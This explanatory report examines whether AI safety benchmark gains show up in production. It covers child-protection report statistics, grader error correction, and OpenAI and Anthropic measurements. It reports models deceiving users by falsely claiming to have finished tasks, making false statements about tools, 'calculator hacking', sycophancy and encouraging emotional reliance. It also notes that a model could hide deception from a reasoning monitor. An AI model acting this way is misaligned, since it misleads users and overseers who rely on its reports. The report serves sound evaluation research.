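Misusers can also move to a new model. Anthropic released a model while the Chinese company MiniMax was running a campaign to copy its models, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours. A more capable model may attract other misusers too, so bans could rise after a release even if the new model refuses more often than the old one.

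### Child-protection reports and the 2025 surge

US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, a reporting system run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received about 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Its report *The Work Never Stops* (2026) puts the 2025 total at more than 1.5 million. If a benchmark showed image generators becoming safer while reports surged like this, the surge would look like proof that the benchmark had been gamed.

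But about 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon, which had scanned public images and videos before training its models on them. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, Amazon's businesses together filed only 64,195 reports in 2024. The surge therefore resulted largely from a safety precaution. Amazon said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

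Most of Amazon's reports didn't concern abuse material. Its software compared each file with digital fingerprints, or *hashes*, of known abuse material. The company told Bloomberg that it had set an "over-inclusive threshold" for a match to avoid missing anything. In a letter to the Senate, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers later found 4,376 of 1,098,047 reports to be correct. The other 99.6% were false positives, which Amazon retracted.

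In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn traces the misunderstanding of the 2025 figures to the reporting form, which has a single box labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for AI-generated images, but also for text requests, uploads of known material and material found in training data. For six months, press reports and a Senate press release took the figures as evidence of vast numbers of AI-generated images.

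Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, concluded that there had never been a massive increase in such images. However, reports from companies other than Amazon did grow, from at most 67,000 in 2024 to about 400,000 in 2025, with about 105,000 of those in the first half of the year. NCMEC's breakdown shows that few of these reports clearly involved AI-generated material.

| Subject of the AI-related reports in 2025 | Reports |
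|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Use of AI tools to alter existing material, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate material from uploads and prompts | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in other training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000 |
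| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

The table's rows add up to about 70,000 less than the 1.5 million total. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes 182,000 reports as involving the possession, generation or attempted generation of AI material. That figure matches the sum of three rows in the table, and 80% of those reports are for altering existing files. The 7,000 and 30,000 reports also don't show how often models complied with requests. The 7,000 include reports of people who only possessed material, which may have come from another company's model or an open-weight one.

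Reporting rules and procedures can also change the figures. Reports of child sex trafficking, a separate category, rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the rise to a 2024 law that requires companies to report such cases. Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it files a report, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Its count for 2026 will therefore probably fall sharply, but the drop won't be evidence that any model has become safer.

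#### OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports

OpenAI's reports rose even faster than NCMEC's total. The 2024 figures in the table come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, and the newest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| | January–June 2024 | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC | 947 | 75,027 | 126,597 |
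| Pieces of content reported | 3,252 | 74,559 | 126,226 |

From 2024 to 2025, the number of reports grew 79-fold but the amount of content only 23-fold. The average report contained 3.4 pieces of content in 2024 and about one in 2025, so part of the rise in reports comes from how OpenAI divided content into them. The number of ChatGPT messages also rose 5.8-fold, according to the figures used in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so reported content per message increased roughly fourfold.

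In its report on the first half of 2025, OpenAI doesn't give a cause for the increase. It says that the count includes supplementary reports and that several reports may concern the same user or file. It also mentions that ChatGPT accepts image uploads. Wider use of that feature would produce more reports, as would better detection. None of these explanations involves a change in how the model answers.

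Anthropic's figures are smaller but more informative. It reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, then 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Over that time, it changed the unit from pieces of content to reports and added classifiers that look for previously unknown material. The newest edition counts reports by detection method, with 12,614 from hash matching and 2,018 from the classifier for new material. That classifier accounts for only 13% of the total, so most of the growth must have another cause, such as more uploads or more extensive scanning.

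With that kind of breakdown, an analyst can at least compare periods using the same detection method. But these reports mostly measure what users upload or request and how much of it the provider detects. An illegal upload leads to a report regardless of how the model responds. Checking a benchmark gain would require a provider to publish how many harmful requests it detected and what share of them the model fulfilled.

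### Correcting for the grader's errors

Amazon's false positives are an extreme case of a general problem with rare failures. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. If the true failure rate is $p$, the flagged rate is

$$\text{flagged rate} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - p) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

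The first part is the failures that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $p$ gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% flags 0.15% of conversations, the true failure rate is $0.0005 / 0.799$, or about 0.06%. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, about 63 contain a real failure. The grader flags 150 conversations, including 50 of the real failures. The other 100 flags, two thirds of the total, are false alarms, even though the grader wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 1,000.

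Amazon's scanner was more accurate than that on harmless files. The company says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least 2 billion, the scanner wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,800. Because real matches were so rare, nearly all its flags were still false.

The correction needs a very precise figure for specificity. The next table keeps the flagged rate at 0.15% and the sensitivity at 80%.

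| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% | 0% |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 67% |
| 99.85% | 0% | 100% |

A difference of 0.05 percentage points in specificity can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. A developer has to run the grader on roughly 100,000 conversations known to be harmless to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value.

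False alarms also hide improvements. If the true rate in the example halves, the flagged rate falls by only a sixth, from 0.15% to 0.125%, because the 100 false alarms per 100,000 conversations remain. An analyst who sees this small drop might wrongly conclude that the benchmark had been gamed.

Comparing two model versions with the same grader solves part of this problem. Subtracting one flagged rate from the other cancels the false alarms, so dividing the difference of 0.025 percentage points by 0.799 gives the true fall of about 0.03 points. Specificity hardly affects this absolute figure, but we still need it to know whether the true rate halved. The method also assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on both models' answers. A new model that discusses dangerous subjects more openly, while still withholding the harmful details, could trigger more false alarms.

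### Prevalence on social media platforms

Social media companies have long published how many posts they remove, and those counts have the same weakness as counts of banned accounts. Some also publish an estimate of *prevalence*. Meta estimates the share of content views on Facebook that were of content violating its rules, and YouTube publishes a similar figure called the violative view rate. Both companies draw a random sample of views and have reviewers judge what people saw, whether or not a classifier had flagged it.

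A removal count and a prevalence estimate can move in opposite directions. Suppose users upload a million violating posts a month and the platform removes 60% of them before anyone sees them. It then improves its classifier and removes 90%. Removals rise from 600,000 to 900,000, which looks like a growing problem, while the number of violating posts that people can see falls from 400,000 to 100,000. If the remaining posts attract as many views each as before and total viewing stays the same, prevalence falls by 75%.

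Prevalence is closer to what a safety benchmark is supposed to predict. It accounts for exposure because the sample represents all views, and a better classifier can't raise it just by finding more violations. The main drawback is the amount of review it requires. If reviewers find 50 violations in 100,000 sampled views, the estimate is 0.05%, with a 95% interval from about 0.04% to 0.07%. Much rarer violations require far larger samples, and for some of them Meta has published only an upper limit.

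A fall in prevalence doesn't identify its cause either, since new filters and departing misusers also lower it. For a chatbot, the equivalent of prevalence is the failure rate in a random sample of production traffic, a sample only the provider can draw. Reviewers make mistakes, and they may not recognise misuse when someone splits a harmful task into several innocent-looking conversations.

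## Failure rates in production traffic before and after a release

A provider can check a claimed benchmark gain by using the prevalence method to measure its own chatbot's failure rate before and after a release. It draws one random sample of conversations with the old model and another of conversations with the new one. A grader with fixed instructions labels each sampled answer as a failure or not, and the provider divides the number of failures in each sample by the number of answers.

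The failure rate accounts for exposure and doesn't depend on users noticing or reporting failures. It depends instead on the grader's sensitivity, which should stay roughly constant if the provider uses the same grader for both models.

A fall in the failure rate doesn't show what caused it. The rate can fall because of changes in users, tasks, filters or the *system prompt* (the standing instructions that a provider puts before every conversation). Grader errors are also a problem when failures are rare. Conversation records seldom show what the user did afterwards, so they usually miss harm outside the chat.

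### Deception by o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares how often two reasoning models, o3 and its successor gpt-5-thinking, deceived users. It defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't. OpenAI used a monitor to check each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, in a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. The table lists these rates alongside the results of three deception tests from the same document.

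| Share of deceptive responses | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an impossible obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Conversations representative of production | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

The failure rate fell on all three tests and in the realistic conversations, but it fell least in the conversations. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible coding tasks, broken tools and requests with missing content, and rewarded it for admitting when it couldn't complete a task. All three tests closely resemble that training, so we would expect the model to improve most on them. Real users also run into broken tools, though, and the failure rate in the conversations fell by more than half, which suggests that much of what the model learned carried over.

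OpenAI monitored a "near-final" version of GPT-5 and published the figures on the day it released the model. The figures therefore can't cover the public's use of the released model, so this isn't quite a before-and-after comparison.

The monitor's errors probably don't undermine the result. On an internal dataset, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If 19% of its flags on o3 were false, false alarms made up 0.9% of o3's responses. If the monitor also raised false alarms on the same share of gpt-5-thinking's responses, correct flags fell from 3.9% to 1.2% of responses, a drop of 69%, and the published figures understate the improvement. The monitor's reliance on the model's written reasoning is a more serious concern, because a model that learned to deceive users without showing it in its reasoning would appear more honest.

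### Conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives evidence for the improvement from production traffic, automated tests on more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area, and clinicians' ratings. The table converts the test scores into shares of undesired answers.

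| Area | Fall in production traffic | Undesired answers on the hard test | Fall on the hard test | Fall in clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% → 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% → 9% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 3% | 94% | 42% |

All nine comparisons show an improvement. The clinicians' ratings are useful because they don't depend on the automated grader, though any two clinicians agreed on an answer only 71–77% of the time. Their percentages aren't comparable with the others because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while OpenAI compared it with the 15 August version of GPT-5.

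For psychosis and emotional reliance, failure rates fell more on the hard tests than in production traffic. The choice of test cases may explain the difference. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these two tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Almost any changed model would do better on a test made from its predecessor's failures, even if it were no better overall. A random sample of traffic doesn't have this bias.

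The size of a benchmark gain also depends on the test. The share of unsafe answers on self-harm fell by 61% on the test in the table, but by 44% and 47% on two other tests in the addendum.

The cause of the fall in failure rates in production traffic is harder to identify. OpenAI attributes the fall for self-harm to the new model together with additional safeguards. It had also begun routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which changes the conversations each model receives.

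OpenAI does not report failure rates before and after the update, sample sizes or margins of error. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of a million messages would contain about 100. To find enough of them, OpenAI has to search with a classifier, and it says it tolerates some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. The new model had been in use for at most 24 days when OpenAI published the figures.

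It is also unclear whether the rates that fell by 65% and 80% are shares of all traffic or only of sensitive conversations. If OpenAI divided undesired answers by all traffic, fewer conversations about suicide would lower the rate even if the model answered them no better. The figures are decent evidence that undesired answers became rarer after 3 October, but weaker evidence of how much rarer, and they don't show how much of the drop was due to the model.

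### Ten benchmark gains and their production rates

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives more detailed figures. The researchers mainly wanted to forecast failure rates before a release, but they also measured the rates in production to check their forecasts. They sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models (the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final answer in each conversation.

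Production rates for nine kinds of disallowed content are listed beside each model's score on Challenging Prompts, a benchmark of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5.1 in eight of the nine categories.

| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | Unsafe answers on the benchmark | Change | Failures per 100,000 turns in production | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 → 17.8 | −53% |
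| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% | −53% | 23.6 → 13.2 | −44% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | −90% | 9.4 → 7.2 | −23% |
| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 → 56.0 | −20% |
| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% | −35% | 5.5 → 5.0 | −9% |
| Graphic violence | 14.5% → 9.1% | −37% | 11.3 → 11.4 | +1% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | −49% | 19.7 → 24.9 | +26% |
| Other sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 → 88.7 | +67% |

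GPT-5.4 brought two more benchmark gains, after GPT-5.1 had brought none over GPT-5. Unsafe answers on the benchmark fell from 7.7% to zero for non-violent wrongdoing, while the production rate fell by 14%. For self-harm, they fell from 4.7% to 1.3%, while the production rate fell by 26%. The production rate fell in seven of the ten cases where the benchmark improved, and in all ten, production improved less than the benchmark. On this evidence, benchmark gains predict the direction of change in production fairly well but are a poor guide to its size.

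Several of the individual changes could be due to chance. The samples contained about 200,000 conversations each for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If each conversation contributed one graded answer, the figures for sexual content involving minors come from about 19 failures for GPT-5.1 and 14 for GPT-5.2. The figures for other sexual content would come from about 106 and 177 failures, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

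That row suggests a gamed benchmark, but a change in what users asked for could also explain it. The production rate is a share of all turns, so it depends on how often people ask for sexual content as well as on how often the model complies. The GPT-5.1 sample runs from 12 November to 9 December, and the GPT-5.2 sample from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the Christmas holidays. If people used ChatGPT less for work and more for erotic fiction over the holidays, the rate could have risen even with a model that complied less often. To settle this, OpenAI would have to publish failures as a share of sexual requests.

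The extremism benchmark showed no difference between the four models, which all had 0% unsafe answers, but the production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8 and finally 4.6 per 100,000 turns.

The same measurements also show that a failure rate that falls after one release can rise after the next. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, answers that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 turns, and false statements about tools, a form of deception, rose from 65 to 207. These figures are for Thinking models, so the first increase doesn't contradict OpenAI's October figures for the default model.

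The sample leaves out some traffic that may well be riskier than average. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the coding tool Codex, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to a user's history. They also used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and someone planning harm could easily have opted out.

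Newer system cards also include rates for realistic traffic, but most are estimates made before release. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, and made similar estimates for GPT-5.5.

### How much rates vary under the same model

A before-and-after comparison assumes that the failure rate would have stayed the same without the release. To test this, Williams and colleagues calculated how much each failure category's rate varied between weeks of the same deployment and compared this with the change when OpenAI replaced one model with the next. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent deployments.

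Week-to-week variation makes a modest before-and-after difference hard to interpret. Suppose a failure's weekly rates per 100,000 turns are 12, 18, 15 and 10 under the old model, then 11, 14, 9 and 12 under the new one. The average falls by 16%, which is well within the normal weekly variation. But a provider could compare the second week with the seventh and report that the rate halved, while a critic could compare the fourth with the sixth and report a 40% increase.

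The finding applies less to large changes. Above the 75th percentile the order reverses, and the biggest changes occurred between models. A fall of 65%, like two of those OpenAI reported in October 2025, is almost a threefold change. Only four of the 27 production changes that Williams and colleagues list for disallowed content were that large. Ordinary variation is therefore less likely to explain the October falls than a drop of 20%, although rates for very rare conversations can vary more.

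Users account for only part of the variation within a deployment. OpenAI also changed the product by updating system prompts and other settings while the models were in use. Small weekly samples add random variation. A sample of 200,000 conversations over seven weeks averages fewer than 30,000 a week, so a failure that occurs 5 times per 100,000 turns would appear about once or twice in a week. Williams and colleagues excluded weeks with unusually small samples, as well as all of GPT-5.4, whose data covered too short a period.

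A provider could make its claim much stronger by publishing weekly failure rates for a month or two before and after the release. If the rate had already been falling for weeks before the release, the new model probably didn't cause the decline. A sudden, lasting drop in the release week is better evidence that it did, especially if the rates of failures the developer hadn't worked on stay the same.

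### Disempowering conversations with Claude

Anthropic's largest published measurement of this kind concerns *disempowerment*, a subtler harm than most refusal benchmarks cover. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. For example, Claude could distort a user's beliefs by confirming a delusion that the government is following them.

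The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Anthropic puts the severe rates at one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions.

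Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader that called every conversation "mild" would also be within one level whenever the human chose anything but "severe". The exact rates are therefore somewhat uncertain.

The study also shows that transcripts capture little of the harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user regretted acting on Claude's advice in 0.018%. They consider both figures lower bounds. Someone who sent a message Claude wrote and lost a friend over it may never tell Claude.

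#### The rising trend

The December sample covers a single week, so it can't show a change between models. Anthropic keeps Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers measured the trend using conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

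This seems to conflict with progress on a related failure. Anthropic says sycophancy has been declining from one generation of models to the next, and Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude could distort beliefs. If sycophancy really declined, we would expect fewer conversations in which Claude could distort beliefs.

But the trend data have the same reporting problem, since users choose which conversations to rate. Anthropic points out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people may send less feedback about those mistakes, so other conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. For example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 480 are complaints about simple errors. If the complaints halve, the 20 are now among 760, and their share rises from 2% to 2.6% even though their number hasn't changed. Anthropic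 also mentions changes in its user base and people growing more comfortable discussing personal matters. It can't separate these explanations, and Sharma and colleagues say that the data don't support blaming any particular model. The rising trend therefore doesn't show whether the decline in sycophancy reached users.

User ratings are a further problem. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average in all three areas. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or judgements, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

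### Random assignment

The best way to isolate a model's effect is to run the old and new models at the same time and assign users to them at random. Each user stays with one model for the whole test, and both groups have the same system prompt, filters and settings. Holidays, news stories and new habits then affect both groups equally. If the grader doesn't know which model wrote each answer, and the failure is rarer in the new model's group by more than chance would explain, the model caused the difference.

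Serving two models in the same period isn't enough for a fair comparison of their failure rates if users choose the model themselves. In December 2025, for example, Claude's users could choose among several models, and those who chose the most expensive one probably brought it different problems.

OpenAI has published one safety result from an A/B test on production traffic, in the GPT-5 system card. It graded a random sample of answers for sycophancy in early tests of gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score had fallen 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The reductions on the benchmark and in real use were similar, which makes this the best published evidence that a safety gain carried over to real users.

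OpenAI calls its A/B measurement of sycophancy in gpt-5-main preliminary, and doesn't report the number of users, the actual rates, or how it assigned people to models. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training the model. If the same grader produced that score and the A/B result, gpt-5-main may partly have learned to score well with that grader. Correcting for that would take ratings by people who hadn't helped design the grader, since random assignment can't do it.

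An easier design gives both models the same real prompts and compares their answers. This rules out differences between users, but it can't show how a conversation would have continued, since the user replied to only one of the answers. OpenAI compared factual errors this way before releasing GPT-5. With browsing on, it found errors in 12.7% of o3's claims and 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's, a fall of 65%. The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that the models answered without the web, where the error rate fell from 46% to 40%. This is probably because most of the gain on real prompts came from better use of search or appeared in longer answers.

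Randomly assigning users to the old or new model would let a provider study harm outside the conversation. A month later, the provider could ask both groups whether they had acted on the model's advice and whether they regretted it, and any difference beyond chance would be due to the model. Anthropic lists user interviews and randomised trials as future work on disempowerment. Random assignment doesn't make rare failures easier to find, since detecting a halved failure rate still takes about 49 failures in the old model's group. A provider also may not want to keep thousands of people on a model it believes is less safe.

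## Forecasts made before release and checked in production

Comparing failure rates before and after a release can show whether a model that scores better on a benchmark also fails less often in use, but only once the model has been released. A stricter test is to finalize a forecast from pre-release results before looking at any production data, and then measure its error. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They forecast failure rates with a method called *deployment simulation* and compared the method with one of OpenAI's existing safety benchmarks. This appears to be the most direct published check of whether safety tests predict what happens in use.

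### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation gives a new model real conversations that users had with the previous one. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in a set-up that resembles ChatGPT.
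3. An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers add any new kind to their list and fix the grader's instructions for every kind. The share of simulated answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real answers from the new model, and the researchers compare that rate with the forecast.

For example, the grader flagged 12.0 of every 100,000 simulated GPT-5.4 answers for helping with non-violent crime. After the release, it flagged 11.4 of every 100,000 real ones.

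The study used 1.3 million production conversations from GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so there are 60 forecasts, 20 for each later release. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and 5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

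### Challenging Prompts as a rival forecast

The rival predictor is Challenging Prompts, the benchmark of difficult production prompts that OpenAI reports in its system cards. It covers nine of the 11 kinds of harmful content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that the benchmark's error rates don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts, but to only 63 per 100,000 turns in production.

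A benchmark like this can still predict whether a failure will become more or less common in use. If the share of unsafe answers falls from one model to the next, the natural forecast is that the failure will become rarer. To predict the rate as well, Williams and colleagues plotted benchmark score against production rate on log scales for the three earlier models and fitted a line for each kind of failure, though three points are very few for such a fit.

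Even the direction of a change can depend on which report's figures are used. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 answered 95.9% of the self-harm prompts safely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model therefore scored higher than the July figure for GPT-5.5 but lower than the April one. OpenAI says that it takes comparison values from the latest versions of older models and that results vary somewhat.

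### Predicting the direction of change

Among the failures that both methods cover, there were 13 cases in which the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The main result is that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven. The table adds the other cases, with 95% intervals calculated from the published counts.

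| Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (64–100%) | 7 of 13 (25–81%) |
| Smaller changes | 8 of 14 (29–82%) | 9 of 14 (35–87%) |
| All changes | 20 of 27 (54–89%) | 16 of 27 (39–78%) |
| GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 (40–97%) | 7 of 9 (40–97%) |

The intervals for the large changes overlap, but the overlap understates the evidence for a difference between the methods because both were tested on the same 13 changes. They disagreed on five, and the simulation was right each time. If each method were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, one of them would be right on all five about 6% of the time.

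Three of the five disagreements concern extremism. All four models had a perfect score on that part of the benchmark, so Challenging Prompts forecast no change, which Williams and colleagues count as wrong. This is a weakness, since a benchmark that every model passes can't forecast a change. But forecasting no change is different from forecasting the wrong direction, which the benchmark did in only two cases where the simulation was right.

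The most important measure for checking a benchmark gain is how often a forecast improvement came true. The simulation forecast a fall in 16 of the 27 cases and was right in 11 of those 16 (69%), almost the same rate as Challenging Prompts, which was right in seven of ten. The simulation was better at forecasting rises, with nine of 11 correct, compared with nine of 14 for the benchmark.

### Predicting the rate

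Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. Some failures are far more common than others under every model, so even a forecast of no change would correlate strongly. In the figures published for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the realised rates, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. Both have a median error of roughly a factor of 1.5.

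Williams and colleagues had planned to test whether the simulation would beat this "no change" forecast for GPT-5.4. They scored each forecast by how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were true. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the study does not support the claim that the simulation predicts rates better than assuming the new model will fail as often as the old one.

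The next table shows some of its successes and failures, in flagged answers per 100,000 turns.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
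| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that false statements about tools would triple. Its worst error was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. It forecast that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

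Three failures largely decided the planned test. The simulation gained about as much from its forecast on tools as it lost on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking turned the average against it. Because the result depends so heavily on so few failures, it doesn't show that the simulation is useless.

A forecast that a failure will become rarer is hard to rely on. For seven types of failure, the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was lower than GPT-5.2's production rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Four of them became rarer, but fabricated facts, calculator hacking and harassment became more common.

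Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where failure rates changed more. It beat the "no change" forecast for eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. However, this split favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 for the first group. A developer deciding whether to release a model also doesn't know which failure rates will change.

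The simulation forecast rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts did for six of nine kinds of failure (p = 0.047). For non-violent wrongdoing, the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 turns based on GPT-5.4's perfect benchmark score. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

#### Changes to the forecasts

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They later made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two errors, both favouring the simulation. The Challenging Prompts estimates were wrong, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The table gives the p-values at each stage.

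| Forecasts | Simulation against "no change" | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts filed before the release therefore didn't significantly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues say the final comparison with Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Still, they published all three versions and corrected errors that had worked in their favour, which makes the rest of their figures more credible.

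(There is a small puzzle about the dates. The measurements ran from 12 to 26 March, described as 7 to 21 days after release, which would put the release on 5 March, a day before the first filing. The difference may just come from time zones, and it hardly matters, since the measurements hadn't begun.)

### Errors from the set-up and from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated set-up differs from the real product or because users have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of conversations from the period when it was in use. If those simulated answers fail at a different rate from the real ones, the set-up must be the cause. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated answers on old and new openings shows how much the change in conversations matters.

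The errors multiply and can partly cancel. For example, if the set-up halves the failure rate and the old openings raise it by half, the forecast is 25% below the true rate, though either error alone would put it off by 50%.

For GPT-5.4, the set-up caused the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the set-up must account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator hacking forecast. The researchers suspect that they generated the answers through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, and say they have since fixed this. They also now think more recent openings would have been better, since failure rates vary from week to week even for the same model.

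The conversations seem to have mattered more for the previous release. An example is the rise in disallowed sexual content under GPT-5.2 (from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns) despite a better benchmark score. The published simulation results help to decide whether the benchmark was gamed or users' requests had changed:

| Model and openings | Disallowed sexual content per 100,000 simulated answers |
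|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 on openings from its own period | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2 on openings from GPT-5.1's period | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.2 on openings from its own period | 100.3 |

On the same openings, GPT-5.2 failed a third less often than GPT-5.1, which agrees with the benchmark. But it failed 2.7 times as often on openings from its own period. The paper doesn't state explicitly which openings belong to each figure, but this reading is consistent with how the figures match the production rates. If it is right, the benchmark gain was probably real, but the change in conversations outweighed it. The openings also contain earlier answers from the model in use at the time, so GPT-5.2 may have helped steer those conversations.

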